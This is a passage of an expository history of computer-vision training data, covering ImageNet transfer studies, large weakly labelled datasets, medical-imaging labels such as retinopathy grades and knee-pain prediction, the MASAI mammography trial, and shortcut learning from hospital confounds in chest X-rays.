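Researchers had assumed that progress on ImageNet was progress in vision generally. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested this with 16 networks whose top-1 accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They measured each network's accuracy on 12 other datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images, and calculated the correlation across networks between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets. A correlation of 1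 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| How they used the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen, with a linear classifier | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned on the new dataset | 0.96 |
| Same design, trained from random weights | 0.55 |

The 0.99 correlation came from networks that Kornblith and colleagues had trained themselves with the same settings. When they downloaded networks that other groups had published, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a handful of training choices, including dropout and label smoothing (which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each label). These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but their effect on transfer was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A designer who cared only about the ImageNet score could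 easily make the features worse for other tasks.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network beat training from random weights in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but sometimes by very little. With the best network, accuracy on 196 models of car was 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% without, and on 100 kinds of aircraft it was 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the car dataset does, but it sorts them into only 10 categories, such as "sports car". These coarse labels seem to have mattered here, in contrast to Huh's result with broader tasks. Pretraining reliably saved time, because fine-tuned networks got close to their best accuracy about 17 times faster.

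*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as classifying pictures from satellites or automatic wildlife cameras. On several of them, a better ImageNet score brought no consistent improvement. Exceptions included one set of wildlife-camera pictures, on which even very recent models did better.

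The two studies covered a similar range of networks, so the datasets probably explain the difference in results. Kornblith's 12 datasets came largely from the web, as ImageNet did, and many of their pictures show one subject that somebody chose to photograph. A wildlife camera takes a picture whenever something moves, often at night and with only part of the animal in the frame. Networks lose some accuracy even on new web photographs of ImageNet's own categories, so it is not surprising that small gains on ImageNet disappear on pictures like these.

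### Training without ImageNet

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick (who had led the R-CNN work) and Dollár questioned whether detectors needed ImageNet. They used COCO, a detection dataset with 118,000 training photographs, each with labelled boxes and outlines for about seven objects. They trained the same detector on it from ImageNet weights and from random weights.

On the usual training schedule, random weights looked much worse, at 36.8 points of average precision against 40.3. With three times as many steps the two were level. This is a fair comparison, because the pretrained network had already gone through ImageNet about 100 times before it saw COCO. The team then cut the number of COCO photographs:

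| COCO training photographs | Random starting weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Pretraining on ImageNet started to matter a great deal when the number of training photographs fell to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500. It also mattered on PASCAL VOC, which had 15,000 training photographs but only two or three labelled objects in each. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that ImageNet pretraining was a "historical workaround" for a shortage of data and computing power.

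Their result doesn't show that networks can do without human labels, because people had outlined some 70,000 objects by hand in the ten thousand COCO photographs. That is far more work per picture than saying whether it shows a whippet. The team had replaced easily made labels for a related task with more laborious labels for the task they wanted the network to do, and they recommended that others do the same where they could.

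Labels are hardest to collect in medicine, because doctors' time is costly, and by 2019 hospitals' image-reading programs almost always started from ImageNet weights. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this practice on about 200,000 photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose eye disease in diabetics. They measured the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. ResNet-50 scored 96.4% when it started from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. A network with about a twentieth as many weights scored 95.8% either way, although its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was only 73.5%, against 92% for ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, pretraining helped with some conditions and hurt with others.

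Starting from ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6% when it was trained on only 5,000 retinal photographs, but the smaller networks gained 0.3 points or less. Raghu and colleagues infer that pretraining mainly helps networks that are too big for the task. They also found that fine-tuned networks reused ImageNet's features only in the lowest couple of layers, and that copying just the scale of the pretrained weights, without the features, made training much faster. This explanation is persuasive, but it is weaker as practical advice, because the pretrained ResNet-50 was still the best of the networks they tried on 5,000 photographs.

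### Why the answers differ

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. R-CNN was developed with a small dataset, before normalization methods made it possible to train detectors from random weights. Kaiming He and colleagues had those methods and many more labelled objects. The retinal dataset was large but had only five grades. A sign of disease in its images may be a red dot a few pixels wide, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually has one large subject.

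Some of these studies also measured different things. Kornblith's correlations show which network designs do best, and a design can be better for cars and aircraft even when ImageNet's weights add almost nothing. Yosinski's gain is harder to reconcile with He's results, since it appeared with 645,000 labelled photographs in the target set. The most likely reason for the difference is that both of Yosinski's tasks involved naming the main object in a web photograph. Detection also requires exact positions, which ImageNet's labels don't include, and the detectors in He's study placed boxes slightly more precisely when they started from random weights.

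ImageNet's labels substituted for labels that a project didn't have. They helped most when the project had a large network, at most a few thousand pictures, and a task similar to ImageNet's.

### Three hundred million images, then a billion

If a million labels were this useful, a hundred times as many might give much better features. Most laboratories could not afford to hire people to label that many images. At the 0.4 cents that Han and colleagues paid for each look at an image, having 300 million images looked at once each would cost $1.2 million, not including the cost of checking candidates that were rejected. But Google and Facebook had images that already came with rough labels.

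Google's JFT-300M has 300 million images and 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. Software assigned the labels, and about 20% are wrong, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). Category sizes are very uneven, with 2 million images of flowers but fewer than 100 images in each of more than 3,000 categories. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Google's researchers pretrained a network on JFT-300M, which took two months on 50 graphics processors. On COCO detection, it scored 2.4 points higher than a network pretrained on ImageNet, and a network pretrained on both datasets scored 3.1 points higher. On PASCAL VOC, the gain was about 5 points.

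Facebook used Instagram hashtags as labels. People add hashtags to help others find their pictures, so the tags often name something visible. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), which returned to the method, lists the hashtags' flaws. Some, such as #repost, have nothing to do with the image. Several tags can mean the same thing, one tag can mean several things, and most of what is in a photograph goes untagged.

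*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) describes a network trained to predict 1,500 hashtags on nearly a billion Instagram images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 84.2%, 4.6 points better than the same design trained on ImageNet alone. The 1,500 hashtags matched ImageNet's categories, and they gave better results on the 1,000-category test than a larger set of hashtags did. Huh and colleagues noted that an earlier attempt with 100 million tagged Flickr photographs had produced no substantial gain over ImageNet, despite using far more images.

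Much of the label noise in both datasets is probably random, so it largely averages out over hundreds of millions of examples, and fine-tuning on cleaner labels corrects some of the rest.

### How slowly accuracy grows

Google's team concluded that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 150 million images to 300 million helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. Dividing the gains in these studies by the number of doublings gives a rough rate. The first two rows below use a supplementary experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who trained AlexNet on reduced versions of ImageNet.

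| Change in labelled images | Measure | Total gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 250 to 500 per category | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet, 500 to 1,000 per category | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet to JFT-300M (about 230 times) | COCO detection | 2.4 to 3.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| ImageNet to nearly 1 billion Instagram images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 4.6 | about 0.5 |
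| ImageNet to Instagram, 3,000 times as many | COCO detection | about 1.5 | about 0.1 |

The rows use different networks and measures, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The first two rows also show results on the task that the labels describe, where extra labels help most. Huh and colleagues had already found that, as they added photographs, transfer to other tasks improved much more slowly than ImageNet accuracy.

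Researchers drew opposite conclusions from these slow gains. Google's team noted that JFT improved results on COCO by more than a recent doubling of network layers had, and took this as a sign that more data could still help a lot. Kaiming He and colleagues, whose result is in the last row of the table, thought the returns were shrinking so fast that the effort would be better spent on labels for the target task. Their argument looks stronger for detection, but for naming objects, the 4.6-point gain removed more than a fifth of the remaining errors. No worker had to label an extra picture, although the training needed computing power that few laboratories had.

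### ImageNet pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers could not replace ImageNet with either of the larger datasets. JFT-300M is internal to Google, while outsiders can view Instagram's public photographs but may not collect them for research. ImageNet-trained networks were free. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) describes ImageNet and its larger subsets as the most common starting datasets because of their size and general categories.

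Researchers were still reusing ImageNet networks in 2025. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025), a study of how to predict which pretrained network will suit a new task, used ImageNet as a starting dataset, along with three others covering scenes, plant and animal species, and birds. Some of its 12 target tasks used aerial or medical images. Doubts about the practice remain greatest in medicine. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) reports good results from ImageNet weights on colour medical pictures but inconsistent ones on grey-scale scans, whose features differ greatly from those of ordinary photographs.

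In 2026 the free weights are still a sensible default for a small project with a few thousand labelled pictures and one graphics card. Developers of the largest vision models have mostly moved to pretraining that needs no category labels.

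## 2016 to 2026: tasks where experts are poor judges

Nearly anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a sofa, and people who know dogs can identify the breed of most of those in ImageNet. Medical images are often harder to label, because specialists may disagree about a sign of disease, or no doctor may be able to see it at all. A network trained on doctors' readings then learns from unreliable labels and, as with ImageNet, testing it against more of their readings can't show that it has become better than the doctors.

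Some researchers have responded by collecting better opinions, mainly by having experts discuss the images they disagree on. Others use outcome labels, which come from a test result, such as a biopsy, or from what later happened to the patient, rather than from a person's reading of the image.

### Expert grades for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause vision loss. Clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. A grader rates each photograph on a five-step scale (none, mild, moderate, severe, proliferative), and patients rated "moderate" or above need closer follow-up.

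Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google (2016) trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*. Members of a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The network started from ImageNet weights, which sped up training and improved the results.

The team tested it on two sets of photographs from other patients, using the majority opinion of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the right answer. The AUC was 0.991 on one set and 0.990 on the other (1 is perfect). On the larger set, it flagged 90.3% of the photographs that the panel thought needed referral (its sensitivity) and passed 98.1% of the rest (its specificity). With a lower threshold, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 93.4%.

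These scores measure agreement with a panel. The doctors who graded the training photographs agreed with each other about referral 95.5% of the time, but they could still have been missing the same things.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how many cases doctors miss. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist alone had found only 74% to 82% of moderate or worse cases, though with very few false alarms (99% specificity). A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were found only through discussion.

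Many of these misses look like random slips. If three graders each find 78% of cases and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote will find about 88%, as it did here. More votes would have found some of the remaining cases.

Other mistakes were systematic. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and the researchers examined the 193 cases where its majority differed from the specialists' consensus. In 36% of them the panel had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In 20% the cause was an artefact, typically dust or a mark on the lens that looked like disease. The same speck can appear in many photographs from one camera, so a network could learn to treat it as a symptom. Discussion corrected many of these errors, but it could not correct a mistake that all three specialists had made.

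The consensus grades improved the network even though the team didn't train on them. The team trained it on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, then used 3,737 with consensus grades to choose settings such as the size of the input image. A microaneurysm that filled one pixel in the 299-pixel-wide images used by the 2016 network would fill nearly seven pixels in the new network's 779-pixel-wide images.

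The size of this improvement depended on the quality of the labels used for scoring. For detecting mild or worse disease, larger images raised the network's AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the team scored it against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 when they scored it against a majority vote. A developer with only the cheaper majority-vote labels might have decided that larger images weren't worth the extra computation.

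The final network agreed with the consensus about as well as individual specialists did. Its weighted kappa was 0.84, and the specialists' scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical grades, and it penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The specialists said they had been more precise in these discussions than doctors usually are in practice, so the network was trained and tested against a higher standard than that of routine care.

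### Labels from instruments and records

Discussion can't help graders judge what the human eye can't see in a photograph. Diabetes can also make the centre of the retina swell, which is hard to judge from a flat photograph, so Krause's graders used yellowish deposits called hard exudates as a proxy. In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2018) instead took the labels from optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, and trained a network to predict them from ordinary photographs.

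Another Google team asked what else a retinal photograph might contain. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The labels came from questionnaires, physical measurements, blood tests and medical records. For quantities such as age, the team compared the network's average error with the error from guessing the average for everybody:

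| Prediction | Network | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Age | off by 3.3 years | off by 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | off by 11.4 mmHg | off by 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index | off by 3.3 | off by 3.6 |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |

The result for sex is the most surprising, because doctors had not thought that a retinal photograph showed it. No panel of ophthalmologists could have labelled the images by sex, even after discussion, but the patients' sex was already recorded in their medical records.

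The team then trained a network to predict who would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator. But the test group included only 150 such events, so the network's AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.74. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66. Since the network can estimate age to within about three years, it may have learned to predict these events from little more than the patient's age.

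*Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) used 165,907 retinal images to predict cardiovascular events over five years. It found that its system, which also received each patient's age, sex and ethnicity, was at best 12% more accurate than a standard risk score.

Networks can also identify a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. *Reading Race*, a 2021 preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, reported this finding, and the version published in 2022 lists Judy Gichoya first. The finding matters because a network trained for another purpose could use race as a clue, and a doctor looking at the same X-ray would have no way of noticing.

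### Cancers that appear later

Researchers can also label a scan with a diagnosis made years later. Mirai, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Sybil, from the same university, uses one chest scan to estimate the risk of lung cancer over six years. Many of the scans labelled "cancer" show no tumour that a radiologist could see.

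The best evidence on whether a prediction helps patients comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national programme. It was the only randomised trial of AI in breast screening with reported results at that point, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

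The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial program scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

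The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. In groups of about 53,000, that is a difference of roughly 11 women, which could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that the AI procedure was no worse than two radiologists, and they did.

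The evidence for finding more cancers at the screening itself is stronger. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports 29% more cancers found and 44% less reading work for radiologists. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and standard screening had a sensitivity of 73.8%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that the screening found. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 73.8% implies that standard screening found about 5.0 per 1,000. An increase of 29% brings this to 6.4, and

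6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80%

The AI procedure found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have been found within two years. Some were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught at a later stage, and finding those earlier is a benefit. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Two years of follow-up can't show how many were of each kind, though AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers and 27% fewer of the more aggressive subtypes.

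The researchers concluded that health services could consider adopting the procedure. They thought the case was strongest where radiologists are in short supply, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The trial tested a program and radiologists working together, and a radiologist still read every mammogram, so it doesn't show how well the program would do alone.

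### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

A study of knee X-rays compares an expert's label with a patient's. Doctors measure osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no sign of disease) to 4 (severe). Kellgren and Lawrence developed it on white British patients and published it in 1957. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade.

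There are two possible explanations. Black patients may have more causes of pain outside the knee, such as stress or isolation. Or their knees may have damage that the grade doesn't record. Doctors treat damage inside the knee with physical therapy, drugs and surgery, so a patient whose pain they wrongly attribute to stress may miss treatment that would work.

In 2021 Emma Pierson, David Cutler, Jure Leskovec, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer tried to separate the two explanations by training a network to predict pain from the X-ray. They reasoned that if an image predicts pain, the cause is probably in the knee. According to National Academies slides on the study, nobody had done this earlier partly because X-rays matched to the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find than X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, which every hospital stores.

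The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were likely to develop it. At each visit, participants had X-rays and filled in a questionnaire that scored the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning no pain. Each observation was one knee at one visit. The team developed the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients.

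The network was a small residual network that started from ImageNet weights. For each knee, training minimised

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Y is the patient's pain score and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. The Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and λ sets how much weight they get. The network's only input was the X-ray, but the second term pushed it to learn features that radiologists consider meaningful. So even this network learned partly from experts, and also from the workers who had checked ImageNet's photographs.

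As a check, the team trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologist's grade. It accounted for 87% of the variation in the grade, so the design could imitate a radiologist's grading well. When the team trained it on pain, its score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. Both figures are low because pain depends on many things that X-rays don't show.

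To measure the racial gap, the team fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × (severity)

Here *b* is the difference in pain that remains between Black and other patients whose knees look equally bad. The team computed it with no severity measure, then with the radiologist's grade, then with the network's score, and did the same for income and education:

| Severity measure | Racial gap (points) | Income gap | Education gap |
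|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Network's score | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologist's grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's score for 43%, with a plausible range of 33% to 56%.

The network's score still predicted pain better than the radiologist's grade when the team sorted it into five levels with as many knees in each as the radiologists' levels had, so its advantage didn't come only from using a finer scale. The sorted score matched the radiologist's grade only 49% of the time. The 19 features that radiologists had scored accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score, so a good deal of it came from things radiologists weren't recording. For the 22% of observations with an MRI scan, the network's score accounted for 52% of the racial gap, and radiologists' readings of the MRI accounted for 2%.

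### Could the network be reading race?

Networks can recognise race in X-rays, so this one could have learned to identify Black patients and predict more pain for them. That would shrink the racial gap in the table even if the network had learned nothing about their knees.

Pierson's team had anticipated the objection. The score still predicted pain after they took race, income and education into account, and its weight in the equation fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. It also predicted pain better than the radiologist's grade within each racial and economic group. These checks show that the score contains real information about pain, but they can't rule out that it also contains some information about race and that this contributes to the 43%.

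In another experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, and separately on five racially mixed sets of the same size. The network trained without Black patients could hardly have learned that Black patients' X-rays go with more pain, yet it still accounted for about 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologist's grade did. The networks trained on mixed sets accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

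Twenty per cent is therefore the more cautious estimate of how much of the gap comes from visible damage that the grade leaves out. The team attributes the rest of the improvement to training on a diverse group, which lets the network learn kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the network learned to recognise race instead.

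The team also checked whether the network had learned to recognise the hospital and not the disease, by training on four of the study's five sites and testing on the fifth. Averaged over the five choices of test site, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the unfamiliar site, compared with 7% for the grade. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* says that the researchers set out to answer "definitively" whether the pain came from the knee. The result is strong evidence that some of it did, but the share is uncertain.

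### Who would get surgery

Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that has a high grade. Pierson's team simulated a rule that required severe pain and severe damage for surgery, then replaced the radiologist's grade with the network's score while keeping the number of "severe" knees the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were severely painful but didn't qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

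Because the total was fixed, other knees must have lost their "severe" rating. The simulation shows who would move up the list, but nobody has shown that those people would benefit from an operation. The team called this part of the work speculative.

Said Ibrahim, a professor at Weill Cornell Medicine who wasn't involved in the study, thought the result should make doctors re-evaluate their methods. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Using patient feedback in healthcare artificial intelligence could reduce health disparities* (2021) reports that he also thought it could reduce inequalities in surgery, since African American patients are about 40% less likely than others to receive a knee replacement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as its main example for the same reason. Researchers had often used machine learning to detect unfair treatment, but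 this team built a program to remedy it.

### Later tests on knees

Hill, Byrum and colleagues at Dartmouth repeated the pain prediction on the same patients in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023). Their simpler network, which was given one knee at a time at low resolution, accounted for 14% of the variation in pain, close to Pierson's 16%. Its typical error was 15.7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 17 from guessing the average for everyone, so it is little help in estimating one person's pain.

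Hill and colleagues also looked at the knees whose grades were most misleading. Among knees that radiologists had graded 0, 710 were painful, and the network identified 404 of them. Among knees graded 4, 88 had little pain, and it identified 13. The 404 does not include knees the network wrongly flagged as painful. A similar classifier in the paper, for pain scores below 90, caught 62% of the painful knees but also wrongly flagged 39% of the others. Another, for pain scores below 50, almost always predicted "no", so it was 96% accurate but found only 4 of the 472 knees with pain that bad.

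*Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction* (Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested pain prediction on different patients. It used 33,138 knee images from 17,157 patients at Emory University in Atlanta, with pain scores from 0 to 10 that clinics had recorded within a week of the X-ray. It compared an ordinary convolutional network with two general-purpose medical models, RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP. RAD-DINO was trained on medical images without labels, and BiomedCLIP on medical images paired with text.

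All the models were off by about two points on average. BiomedCLIP did no better overall when it also received a written description of the radiologist's grade, but its errors were then more even across groups of patients. General models can replace a specially trained network for this task, but they are still limited by how much an X-ray reveals about pain. Chavoshi and colleagues reported similar errors for patients of different races, but they did not report how much of the racial gap in pain the predictions accounted for. Pierson's central result therefore still lacks a published test of that kind on these patients.

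A smaller British study tested a network trained on the expert's label instead. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* compared the network's Kellgren–Lawrence grades with those of clinicians in 359 people in their seventies. Clinicians' grades predicted pain and poor function moderately well, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.70, and the network's grades did about as well in women. A network that reproduces the grade can save a radiologist's time, but nothing in its training teaches it to detect pain that the grade misses.

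### Labels that exist only for some patients

One weakness of outcome labels is that doctors don't investigate everybody. A woman whose mammogram looks normal doesn't have a biopsy. If developers treat her as healthy, any cancer the radiologist missed enters the training set with the wrong label, and the network learns to miss similar cancers. If they leave such women out, the network learns only from women whom a radiologist already suspected of having cancer.

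In the Swedish trial, interval cancers were 26% of the known cases under standard screening, so a developer who relied only on screening results would have labelled about a quarter of the women with known cancer as healthy. Following patients for years, as Mirai's developers did, corrects many of these labels, though patients who move away or drop out are lost to follow-up.

Volunteers for medical studies are also unusual. Poplin's heart-risk data came from UK Biobank, whose participants were relatively healthy. This is one reason the data included so few heart attacks to learn from. The Osteoarthritis Initiative excluded people with severe narrowing of the joint in both knees, and by the eighth year 35% of participants were missing their visits. A network may do worse on patients who are absent from the data, and this won't show up in testing because the test set lacks them too.

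### Labels that measure the wrong thing

An outcome label can also be accurate and still misleading. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a program that used health costs to represent health needs when helping decide which patients should receive additional care. Mullainathan (2021) explained in a talk that at every level of health, Black patients in the United States use less health care than white patients, partly because white patients have better access to it. A program that accurately predicts use of care will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

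Suppose two people are equally ill. One costs the health system $10,000 a year, and the other costs $6,000 because she struggles to get appointments. A program that ranks people's health by predicted cost will rate her as healthier, even if it predicts both figures perfectly. More data won't fix this, just as it wouldn't fix the errors of workers who called Samoyeds white wolves, though here each label correctly records what was spent.

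Surgery has the same flaw when used as a label. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes a model that predicts who will have a knee replaced. It was developed on 3,026 patients, of whom 495 had the operation, and tested on the 4,796 patients of the Osteoarthritis Initiative. In Pierson's data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the odds of knee surgery were about a fifth lower for Black patients and more than a third lower for patients on low incomes. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to estimate how many operations to expect, but using it to decide who needs an operation would repeat the existing inequality.

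Patients' reports of pain are closer to what doctors want to treat, but they also reflect stress, mood and how a person uses a questionnaire. The network's only input is the image, so it can predict only the average pain of people whose X-rays look alike, and anything unrelated to the image averages out. Influences that show up in the image remain. Body weight is visible in a knee X-ray and is associated with pain, so Pierson's team checked that the score still beat the grade among people of similar weight.

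### Predictions a doctor cannot check

When a network flags diabetic retinopathy, an ophthalmologist can check the image for bleeding and decide whether to believe the result. Doctors have no comparable sign to check when a network predicts a heart attack from a retinal photograph or pain from an X-ray of a knee that appears normal.

Developers often offer heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. Pierson's team made theirs by covering one patch of the X-ray at a time and recording how much the predicted pain changed. The maps highlighted the joint and its surroundings, which is reassuring, but the team could not say which features of the knee the network was using.

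Poplin's maps are an even weaker explanation. They highlighted blood vessels for age and blood pressure, which makes medical sense, but for body mass index they highlighted the whole image or its circular border. The team also made the maps with smaller, less accurate networks than those behind the main results, so the maps may not show how the more accurate networks worked.

Pierson's team suggested showing doctors the score and a heat map as an aid, but warned that they might trust it too much or too little. A doctor who overrules the score whenever the X-ray looks normal will ignore it in exactly the cases where it adds information, while one who always accepts it can't catch its mistakes.

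The alternative is to check the predictions as a group by following patients, as in the Swedish trial. For the knee score, researchers would take patients whose disease is severe by the score but not by the radiologist's grade, offer surgery to a random half, and compare the two groups' pain a year or two later.

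## 2018 to 2021: what networks learned from the labels

A label such as "whippet" names what is in a photograph but doesn't show which part of the image is the dog and which is the sofa it is lying on. Gradient descent strengthens any feature that correlates with the label, so a network may learn a background or a texture where a person would use shape. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It can happen even when every label is right, and a test set from the same source as the training set won't reveal it.

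### How a shortcut wins

Suppose a network is trained to tell Samoyeds from white wolves on equal numbers of each. (The numbers here are invented.) In the photographs, 90% of the Samoyeds stand on a lawn and the rest on snow, while 90% of the wolves stand on snow and the rest on a lawn. A Samoyed's tail curls over its back and a wolf's hangs down, so the tail always distinguishes them, but it is visible in only half the photographs.

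| What the network uses | Accuracy in training | Average loss in training | Accuracy if both animals stand equally often on grass and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 90% | 0.33 | 50% |
| Tail only | 75% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Both | 95% | 0.16 | 75% |

A network gets a lower loss by using the lawn in the background than by using the animal's tail, though the lawn has nothing to do with the animal. The lawn is probably easier to learn too, since a small filter can detect green almost anywhere in the picture. A network that uses both the lawn and the tail scores 95% on new photographs from the same source. When the backgrounds change, its accuracy falls to 75%, and it is 90% confident in its mistakes. More photographs from the original source would not help, because they would show the same lawns.

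A difference like this between the training data and the data a model meets later is called distribution shift.

### The hospital in the X-ray

Pierson's team tested its knee network at an unfamiliar hospital because networks can recognise where an X-ray came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had shown how much this can matter, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was the label on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that extracted labels from the hospital's reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

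A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because the network could also raise it by ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. A rule that does only this, without using the X-rays, had an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH, and the rule's AUC is roughly the average of those two shares.

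A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The team learned only after looking through the images that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that the archive stored the emergency images with their brightness inverted.

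Recognising the hospital doesn't prove that a network uses it to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested this by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
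| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

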